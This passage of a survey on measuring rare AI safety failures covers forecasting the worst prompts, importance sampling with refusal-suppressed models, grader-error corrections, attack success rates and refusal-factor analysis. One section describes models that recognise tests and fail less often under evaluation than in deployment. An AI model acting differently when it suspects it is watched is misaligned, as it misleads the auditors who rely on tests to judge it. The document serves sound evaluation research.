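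Feng and colleagues offer an extended model in which a fraction π of prompts never fails, so the predicted share of prompts that fail levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. The auditor still has to estimate π from the same clean prompts, but could check the estimate directly by running a random subset of them another 1,000 times each.

### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

The Beta model describes all the prompts together, but a developer may be more concerned about the worst prompt that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate its failure probability from the ten test prompts with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability p to a score

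ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ, and extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the upper tails of many distributions approach this shape as the sample grows.

Under this model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in a million runs and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will fail about 0.2% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

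Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a log-normal model fitted to all the test prompts. Forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

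Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without sampling replies. In a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. However, that test used 100 to 500 runs per prompt, so it covered much higher failure probabilities, where there is less room for large errors.

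The longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude, from 100 prompts to 90,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. But a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, about twice the range they tested.

A straight line through the ten highest scores can also miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 50,000 belongs to a kind that nearly always causes a failure, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none. The line may then fit the test scores perfectly and still give a forecast far too low. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which won't hold if users change their requests in response to the model. An auditor can hold back some prompts and try to forecast the worst of them, but this checks the line only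 within the range of the available data.

### Importance sampling

Extreme-value forecasts need a failure probability for each prompt, and counting failures is an expensive way to measure small ones. Importance sampling needs fewer runs. The auditor samples replies from a proposal model, a version of the original that fails more often, and corrects for the difference by weighting each failure. The estimate from k replies is

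(1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that reply, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal model does.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful reply once in 10,000 runs, and the proposal model gives it 20% of the time. Each harmful reply from the proposal model gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 runs of the proposal model will produce the reply, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million runs for the same precision. Real gains are much smaller, because harmful replies differ and their weights vary.

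Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the idea on small transformer models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a randomly drawn input would make a model choose a specified next token, so they changed the distribution of inputs rather than the model. Importance sampling beat random sampling, and it usually beat a method that fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated its tail.

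Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full replies. They altered each model's internal activations to make it refuse less often, then mixed the altered model with the original to keep the importance weights from varying too much. They chose the mixture they expected to give the most precise estimates. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct runs per prompt but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

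At such low rates, even 10,000 direct runs are a poor check. One failure in 10,000 runs gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, with the upper bound more than 200 times the lower. Angell and colleagues also excluded prompts that had no failures in the direct runs, which removed 82% of the prompts for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4. Some of their published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are far too low for any direct count to confirm.

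An estimate can look precise and still be wrong if the original model fails in a way that the proposal model rarely does. Suppose half the failures in the example above are of a second kind, which the proposal model produces only once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 500 runs has a 99.5% chance of containing none of this kind, so the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, with a standard error that still looks small. The method is correct on average only because the other 0.5% of samples give estimates that average about 100 times the true rate.

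A precise estimate for one wording of a request may also be a poor predictor for other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the worst rewording. They then used estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest probability among the rest, and these predictions were good. However, a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, so predicting the highest probability among new requests would probably be harder.

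The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models seldom have.

### Extrapolating from interpolated models

In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also start from a version of the model that refuses less often. They create a series of models between that version and the original, measure the failure rate where failures are common, and extrapolate to the original instead of weighting replies.

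A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The intermediate models combine the two sets of scores:

logits = α × original + (1 − α) × altered

The parameter α ranges from 0, which gives the altered model, to 1, which gives the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that when the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. If the rate were 30% at α = 0.5 and 3% at α = 0.7, it would fall tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, reaching about 0.1% at α = 1.

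They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with HarmBench prompts that had produced no failures in 100 runs. They ran each prompt 100,000 times to separate the prompts that produced at least one failure from those that produced none, and measured how well each method distinguished the two groups. Their method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested used only the fully altered model, without the mixing and selection that Angell and colleagues used to improve precision.

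The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt from the failing group than to one from the other group. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying every estimated rate by 100 would leave it unchanged. The test therefore shows that the method can identify which prompts are more likely to fail, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. With at most 100 runs at each α, the lowest rate that can enter the fit is 1%. The comparison, on one small model, reached rates near 1 in 100,000, so the method had to extrapolate by about three orders of magnitude.

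Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. If safety training made failures drop sharply close to α = 1, the line could fit every measured point and still give far too high a rate for the original model. The stopping rule can also make the estimate too high. The fit stops at the first α with no failures, so when the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 100 runs is either excluded or gives an estimate of at least 1%, which tends to flatten the line. A developer could test the extrapolation on prompts with failure rates around 0.1%, where a few tens of thousands of direct runs would give a reliable estimate.

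### Provable lower bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) avoids extrapolation by adding up the probabilities of specific harmful replies. All possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and a reply's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Nazeri and colleagues assume that a reply with a harmful opening stays harmful whatever follows, so when a search of the tree finds such an opening, it can add the probability of every reply that begins that way.

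The total is a lower bound on the failure probability for that prompt and those sampling settings, because any harmful replies the search missed would only add to it. The search uses the model's internal activations to decide which branches to explore first, and a poor choice lowers the bound but does not invalidate it.

The experiments covered four prompts and two models, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. The highest lower bound on the failure rate was 1.34 in a million, for Llama 3.2 3B. If that were the true rate, direct sampling would need about 750,000 replies on average to produce one failure. With the same budget, direct sampling found no failures and gave a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0 to 10%. Together, the two results put the true rate between 1.34 in a million and 10%, a range of about 75,000-fold. For Phi-4, the highest lower bound was about 3 in 100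 trillion.

The bound's meaning also depends on the grader. In three of the four experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, even if the model went on to refuse. For those experiments, the calculation proves that the model can produce the terms in reply to the prompt, but not that it can give useful help.

A lower bound can show that failures are possible and give the developer examples to train against, but it cannot show that failures are rare. To use the same search to prove that a prompt's failure rate is below one in a million, the auditor would have to examine replies that make up more than 99.9999% of the total probability and find them all harmless.

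## Errors that more prompts do not remove

The intervals in the earlier sections describe sampling error, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Bias is an error that every repetition of the audit would share. For example, a grader that labels one harmless reply in a hundred as a failure will do so in an audit of any size. The expected squared error of an estimated rate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and more prompts reduce only the variance.

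A larger audit can therefore give a narrower interval around the wrong value. Suppose the true failure rate in the invented audit is 2.25%, but grading errors raise the expected measured rate to 3.0%. With 600 independent prompts, the 95% Wilson interval still contains the true rate about 73% of the time, because the interval is wide compared with the bias. With 6,000 prompts, that falls to about 4%. With 60,000, a typical interval runs from 2.9% to 3.1%.

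### Correcting for grader error

A grader's sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it labels as failures. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of other replies that it correctly passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the expected observed rate is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

The first term counts the real failures that the grader catches and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

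θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when language models grade other models.

If the grader in the invented audit has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the corrected failure rate is 0.02/0.89, or about 2.2%, instead of the observed 3.0%. About 12 of the 18 flagged replies would be real failures and 6 would be false alarms, and the grader would have missed one or two more failures. The same correction changes the Wilson interval from 1.9–4.7% to 1.0–4.1%, provided the auditor knows the grader's error rates exactly.

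False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, 10,000 replies contain about ten failures. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag about nine of those ten, plus about 100 harmless replies. The observed failure rate would be 1.09%, compared with 1.00% for a model that never failed.

The correction is little help here because it depends heavily on the specificity. If the auditor uses 0.991 instead of the true 0.990, the corrected rate is 0.21%, about double the true rate. Using 0.989 makes it negative. Estimating a specificity near 0.99 to within 0.001 takes about 38,000 human-labeled harmless replies.

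Having people re-check every reply the grader flags takes less work. About 109 checks would remove the false alarms from the 10,000 replies and leave nine real failures, an estimated failure rate of 0.09%. The remaining error comes from failures the grader missed, so the auditor still needs some evidence about the grader's sensitivity.

### How many human labels the correction needs

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people must label a check sample that the grader also labels. If the sample contains m₁ real failures and m₀ other replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

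[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

Sending more prompts shrinks only the first term. The table gives the standard error for the invented audit, with 100 real failures in the check sample.

| Prompts in the audit | 100 other replies in the check sample | 1,000 other replies |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.35 points | 0.86 points |
| 6,000 | 1.12 points | 0.43 points |
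| No limit | 1.10 points | 0.35 points |

With the smaller check sample, even unlimited prompts would leave a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points around a rate of 2.2%. Lee and colleagues also derive the best way to divide the human labels between failures and other replies. For this audit, the check sample should contain about ten times as many other replies as failures, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

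The auditor could instead skip the automatic grader and estimate the failure rate from the human labels alone. If people label a random sample of replies, adding an unlimited number of corrected automatic labels would reduce the variance by about a third in the invented audit. At a true rate of 0.1%, the correction would make the variance about 13 times larger than with human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

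### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label differently. The auditor has the grader label many replies, has people label a smaller random sample as well, and uses that sample to estimate how far the grader's average is off:

estimate = automatic rate on the large set + (human rate − automatic rate) on the small sample

A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

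estimate = human rate on the small sample + λ × (automatic rate on the large set − automatic rate on the small sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the grader's labels. The best value is the covariance between human and automatic labels, divided by the product of (1 + m/N) and the variance of the automatic labels, where m is the size of the small sample and N is the size of the large set.

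Suppose the grader flags 3.0% of 6,000 replies. In a separate random sample of 600 replies, it flags 20. People find 15 failures in that same sample, 14 of which the grader also flagged. The standard errors below assume the same sensitivity, specificity and true rate as before.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 human labels alone | 2.5% | 0.61 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.1% | 0.55 points |
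| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.2% | 0.50 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.61 | 2.3% | 0.41 points |

With the best λ, the factor that scales the grader's labels, the 600 human labels give as much precision as about 1,300 would without the grader. The method gains precision because the differences between the human labels and the scaled grader labels vary less than the human labels themselves.

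The two corrections make different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled replies to be a random sample from the same population as the rest. The Rogan-Gladen correction only requires the grader to have the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) on the human-labelled replies as on the rest, so the auditor can oversample failures for human labelling. But it is less stable with a weak grader, because its variance grows as Se + Sp − 1 approaches zero.

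Reusing one check sample for every model in a comparison can reverse the ranking, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose the old model's true failure rate is 2.25% and the new one's is 1.5%, but the new model's style lowers the grader's specificity from 0.99 to 0.98. The new model's observed rate is then 3.3%, and correcting it with the old specificity gives 2.6%. The safer model now looks worse, and more prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

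Fiedler found such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For one of the graders, Mistral Large, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered estimates with a separate check sample for each model had close to the intended coverage. Sharing one check sample across models also saves less labeling than it appears to, because the auditor needs labels for each model to find out whether sharing is safe.

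### Measured agreement between graders and people

Real graders' error rates vary with the language, the model and the labels. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared a GPT-4o-mini refusal grader with human labels on 600 replies in six languages, half of them to harmful prompts.

| | Grader: refusal | Grader: not a refusal |
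|---|---|---|
| Human: refusal | 114 | 13 |
| Human: not a refusal | 32 | 441 |

The grader's labels matched the human labels on 92.5% of replies overall, but they gave a refusal rate of 24.3%, compared with 21.2% from the human labels. On harmful prompts, counting an answer as a refusal hides a possible failure. Agreement ranged from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili. With 100 replies per language, the Wilson intervals are 80–93% and 92–99%, so agreement appears to differ between languages, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Agreement also ranged from 89.5% on replies from Llama to 94.5% on those from Gemma.

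Other studies report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi when the grader only separates safe replies from unsafe ones. *IndicSafe* (2026) gives about 0.64 across 12 South Asian languages for GPT-4o with four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous). The lower figure may reflect the extra labels as much as the languages.

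Raw agreement can be high even when a grader detects no failures. At a failure rate of 2%, a grader that passes every reply agrees with people 98% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that agreement between graders was also high partly because one label was much more common than the rest.

Borderline replies are even harder to grade. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 replies and settled their disagreements, but 108 replies remained ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear ones, or 78%. The study deliberately included many replies on which automatic graders disagreed, so 78% understates GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary replies. But good results on ordinary replies may not carry over to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found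 that accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. The check sample should therefore come from the audit's own replies.

### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which an attack on a model succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two such rates supports a conclusion about safety only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. They liken a violation of the first condition to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

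To make the quantities explicit, they ask evaluators to specify a threat model that states what counts as a success, which harmful goals the prompts represent, and what resources and access the attacker has. The evaluator must also say how results from several attempts count towards one goal. The earlier comparison between an attack with 392 tries per prompt and an attack with one try fails on this last point.

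Extra tries can account for much of an attack's apparent strength. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified prompts 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In the study that published the prompts, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a new attack should have to beat simple repetition.

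Grader error can break the second condition even when everything else matches. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right on 80% of the replies from each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the grader catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the other replies as successes. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%.

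Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting grader accuracy separately for each model and attack method, because grader errors can depend on both. They cite a report that graders often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that append strings of nonsense can also produce garbled replies that graders count as successful attacks.

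Some comparisons are reliable despite imperfect grading. If a grader's sensitivity is at least 0.8 and its specificity at least 0.9 on both systems, observed rates of 60% and 5% imply true rates of at least 55% and at most 6.3%, apart from sampling error. Observed rates of 12% and 8% would not be enough to tell which system was safer. A red-teamer who finds one real failure has shown that the failure can happen, whatever its rate.

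### Prompts from the wrong population

Even with a perfect grader, the choice of prompts can bias the estimate. Suppose a model fails on every harmful request in a certain language, and such requests make up 5% of harmful requests in real use but are missing from the test. A test of any size could then find no failures, even though the model fails on at least 5% of real harmful requests. As Kaur argues, a test with no failures therefore does not, by itself, set an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

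Test results can bound the deployment failure rate if we assume that no kind of request is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test population. The deployment rate is then at most w times the test rate. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the upper bound on the test rate is 0.57%, so with w = 10 the bound for deployment is 5.7%. If users send a kind of request that the test population lacks, no finite w exists, so this method gives no bound.

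Kaur compared two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with language models. The similarity figures in the first section came from a method based on shared words. A second method, which used a neural network's representation of each sentence, gave nearly the same result: 0.19 among the test prompts and 0.055 between those prompts and the real queries. By a different measure, the two test sets were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them is not evidence that either represents deployment.

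The comparison does not cover real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of it and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

### Weighting and sampling real traffic

If the auditor knows how common each kind of request is in deployment, the simplest remedy is to weight each category's failure rate by that frequency. Suppose 9 of the 18 failures in the invented audit fall among the 60 fraud prompts, a rate of 15%, and the other 9 fall among the remaining 540, a rate of 1.7%. If fraud makes up 40% of harmful requests in real use, the weighted failure rate is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 1.7%, or 7.0%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The unweighted 3.0% was precise, but it measured the failure rate for the audit's mix of prompts rather than the mix in deployment. Weighting corrects only the mix of categories, so the fraud prompts must still resemble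 the fraud requests that users send.

Sampling the traffic itself avoids that problem. At the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate each day what share of user views went to content that breaks a given policy. Simple random sampling would find few violations, so they give an item a higher chance of selection if it has many views or a high risk score from an existing safety model. If item j has C_j views and selection probability p_j, and Y_j is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated share is

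Σ(C_j Y_j/p_j)/Σ(C_j/p_j)

Dividing by the selection probability p_j corrects for the oversampling. A poor risk score therefore widens the interval but does not bias the estimate, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

The same method could work for model replies. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of a million conversations as risky, and the auditor grades 500 from that group and 500 from the rest. If 50 of the 500 risky conversations are failures and none of the other 500 are, the estimated failure rate is 1% × 10%, or 0.10%. One failure in the low-risk group would represent 1,980 conversations and raise the estimate to 0.30%. The auditor should therefore put more of the sample into the low-risk group if the classifier might miss many failures.

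Dobi and colleagues use a language model to label the sampled items and have people label a random subsample to detect changes in the model's error rates. They describe the Rogan-Gladen correction as an option, but in production they prefer to keep the main measure simple and monitor the error rates. Their system has run daily for over a year. Outsiders cannot check the absolute rates, which are confidential, and the study measures content that users see on a platform rather than replies from a language model. An outside auditor would also need access to the developer's logs, which show only what users asked an earlier model.

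### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Let a be the share of test runs in which this happens, r₁ the failure rate in those runs and r₀ the failure rate in the others. The audit then estimates

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

If a model suspects a test on half of an audit's prompts, and fails on 1% of those prompts and 5% of the rest, the audit's expected failure rate is 3.0%. In deployment, where the model seldom suspects a test, the rate would be close to 5%. Sending more prompts would give a more precise estimate of the 3.0%, but would not bring it closer to the deployment rate.

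Some models' written reasoning includes statements that they may be in a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports such statements in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and prompt set. Holding 5,000 of each model's internal units at the average values they took outside such statements cut the share of runs with a statement to at most 1.4%. One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused less often.

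QwQ-32B's lower refusal rate can't be treated as its rate in deployment, because the intervention also weakened refusal directly. The refusal rate fell even in runs where the model had not mentioned a test, and the absence of such mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. When Feng, Minegishi and colleagues preserved the part of the units' output that promotes refusal, about half of the drop disappeared. The experiment therefore shows that recognising a test and refusing share some internal mechanisms, but it doesn't give a value for r₀.

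Discarding the runs that mention a test doesn't solve the problem either, because those runs may differ in other ways. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) studied Qwen3-32B on the FORTRESS safety prompts. Runs in which the model wrote that someone was testing its abilities complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than runs in which it wrote that someone was testing its limits. These statements probably had a much smaller causal effect. In the comparison closest to a before-and-after test, a statement about testing limits raised refusal by 3.9 points, and one about testing abilities had no clear effect. Even that comparison used runs selected partly by what the model wrote after the statement.

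A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models. A grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to prompts from an honesty test. Yet in every model, a simple classifier using the internal activations distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. The classifier's and grader's scores for individual prompts had a correlation of less than 0.19. A low rate of explicit statements therefore doesn't show that *a* is small. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the models believed they were in a test, however, because it may partly have detected differences in style between the two sources of prompts.

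Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. A less drastic response is to send each request in both an obvious test format and a realistic one and compare the failure rates prompt by prompt. A large difference shows that the format matters, but finding no difference is reassuring only if the realistic version looks real to the model. This is easier to achieve with prompts from past conversations, as in the OpenAI study described earlier.

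## Finding a few common dimensions in refusal data

When many models answer the same prompts, some results predict others. A model that refuses to write one piece of malware will probably refuse to write another, so the second result adds little. If models differ mainly along a few common dimensions, the auditor can describe each model with a few scores and predict how it would respond to prompts it never received, which could make later audits shorter. If refusing to write malware and refusing to reproduce song lyrics vary separately across models, the auditor should report the two rates separately, because a single refusal rate hides which kind of request a model refuses.

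### A worked example

In this invented model-by-prompt table, five models each received three requests for malware and three for copyrighted lyrics. A refusal is 1 and any other reply is 0.

| | Malware 1 | Malware 2 | Malware 3 | Lyrics 1 | Lyrics 2 | Lyrics 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
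| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The analyst first centres each column by subtracting its average, which leaves only the differences between models. Four of the five models refused Malware 1, so a refusal there becomes 0.2 and an answer becomes −0.8. Two of the five refused Malware 2, so a refusal there becomes 0.6 and an answer becomes −0.4.

The analyst then extracts the principal components, the weighted sums that capture as much of the variance between models as possible. Each component has six weights, one per prompt, whose squares add up to 1. These weights are the loadings here, and a model's score on a component is the weighted sum of its centred values. The component's eigenvalue is the variance of these scores.

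| Component | Malware 1, Lyrics 1 | Malware 2 and 3 | Lyrics 2 and 3 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 54% |
| Second | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 31% |

All the loadings on the first component have the same sign, so it measures a general tendency to refuse. Model A scores 1.17 on it, B and C score 0.32, D scores −0.54 and E scores −1.27. Models B and C have the same refusal rate, since both refused four of the six prompts. The second component separates them because it contrasts malware with lyrics. B scores 1 on it, C scores −1 and the other three models score 0.

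Any table produces components, even one of pure noise. In tables of this size filled with independent random numbers, the first component would capture about half of the variance on average. The 54% in the example is therefore no evidence of a general tendency to refuse.

### Three methods and yes-or-no outcomes

Principal component analysis summarises all the variance in the table, including noise and anything peculiar to a single prompt. It can also split one trait into several components when the outcomes are yes or no. Suppose models differ only in caution, and each model refuses a prompt when its caution exceeds that prompt's threshold. A prompt that 10% of models refuse and one that 50% refuse then fit the same ordering of models perfectly, but the correlation between their columns is only 0.33. The difference in refusal rates leaves variance for later components to capture. In a large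 table with evenly spread thresholds, the first three components capture 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, even though the models differ only in caution.

Factor analysis separates the variation that prompts share from the variation specific to each prompt. It models each column as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus a remainder unrelated to the other columns, with the weights (loadings) fitted to reproduce the correlations between columns. The analyst can then rotate the factors to make them easier to interpret, and some rotations allow the factors to correlate.

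Ordinary correlations between yes-or-no outcomes cause the same problem as in principal component analysis. Analysts usually assume that each label comes from a hidden continuous tendency crossing a threshold, and estimate the correlations between those tendencies instead. These estimates are noisy when there are few models, and together they can form a table of correlations that no real data could produce. The analyst then has to adjust the table before extracting components.

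Item response models describe the probability of each outcome directly. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, is

P(model m refuses prompt j) = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where θ_m is the model's level on the trait, here its caution. The prompt's difficulty b_j is the level at which a model refuses it half the time, and its discrimination a_j determines how sharply refusal rises around that level. For a prompt with b = 1 and a = 2, models with θ of 0, 1 and 2 refuse 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, those probabilities are 38%, 50% and 62%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same model for tests of ability, with correct answers in place of refusals. To allow several traits, the analyst replaces the expression inside σ with a_j1θ_m1 + a_j2θ_m2 + … + d_j, where d_j sets how often models refuse the prompt overall.

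The 2PL gives every prompt its own difficulty, so differences in refusal rates don't create extra dimensions. But a small table may not give a finite estimate of a_j. In the example above, Malware 1 separates Model E perfectly from the rest, so the fit keeps improving as a_j grows. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with priors that keep the parameters within a plausible range.

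Less noisy outcomes also help. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted the 2PL to simulated models, some scored right or wrong and others scored by the probability they assigned to the right answer. Adding 50 models scored by probability to 100 scored right or wrong improved the estimates of difficulty and discrimination slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. The probabilities had a lower variance by design. In an audit, a prompt's refusal rate over several runs could similarly serve as a less noisy outcome.

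### BioTIER's two components

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) applied principal component analysis to refusals of biology prompts. It tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts, of which 398 asked for information that models should withhold from general users and 144 were benign. Each model received each prompt ten times, so each cell of the model-by-prompt table is a refusal rate over ten runs.

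The first component, which reflects how often a model refuses, captured 61% of the variance. On the 398 dangerous prompts, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered nearly all the benign prompts, so responses to them varied little and contributed little to the component.

The second component captured 10% and reflects which prompts a model refuses. Anthropic's models scored high on it, and recent OpenAI and Google models scored lower. The prompts' loadings correlated at 0.36 with a rating of how conceptual, as opposed to practical, each prompt was. Marshall and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's models are more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. But the rating accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the loadings.

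In a table of this size filled with independent random numbers, the first component would capture only about 3% of the variance, so both components here are clearly more than noise. But the second may not be a separate trait, because a single ordering of models by caution would alone produce a second component of roughly this size, as in the calculation with evenly spread thresholds. That component would give high scores to the most and least cautious models and low scores to those in between. This pattern fits the contrast between Anthropic's models, most of which refused nearly everything dangerous, and the OpenAI and Google models, most of which refused a moderate share.

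The refusals also came close to a single ordering. Marshall and colleagues found that more cautious models tended to refuse nearly everything that less cautious models refused, plus more. But two of xAI's Grok models refused a noticeably different set of prompts from the models ranked next to them, which a single level of caution can't explain. It would be useful to compare conceptual and practical prompts that the same share of models refuse. If the loadings still differed between the two kinds, the second component would reflect more than caution.

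A model's scores also apply only to the date of the test. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, the refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen by 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fallen by 15 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20. They calculated the new scores with the original loadings, so any change in scores came from the models rather than from a new set of components.

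### Three factors from eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for dimensions across whole benchmarks. They collected one reply per prompt at temperature zero from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable prompts. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every model one estimated ability per benchmark. Factor analysis of these estimates for the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt gave three factors.

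| Factor | Benchmarks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard with the opposite sign | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. These percentages aren't comparable with BioTIER's 61%, because each column here summarises hundreds of prompts, averaging out much of the noise and the quirks of single prompts.

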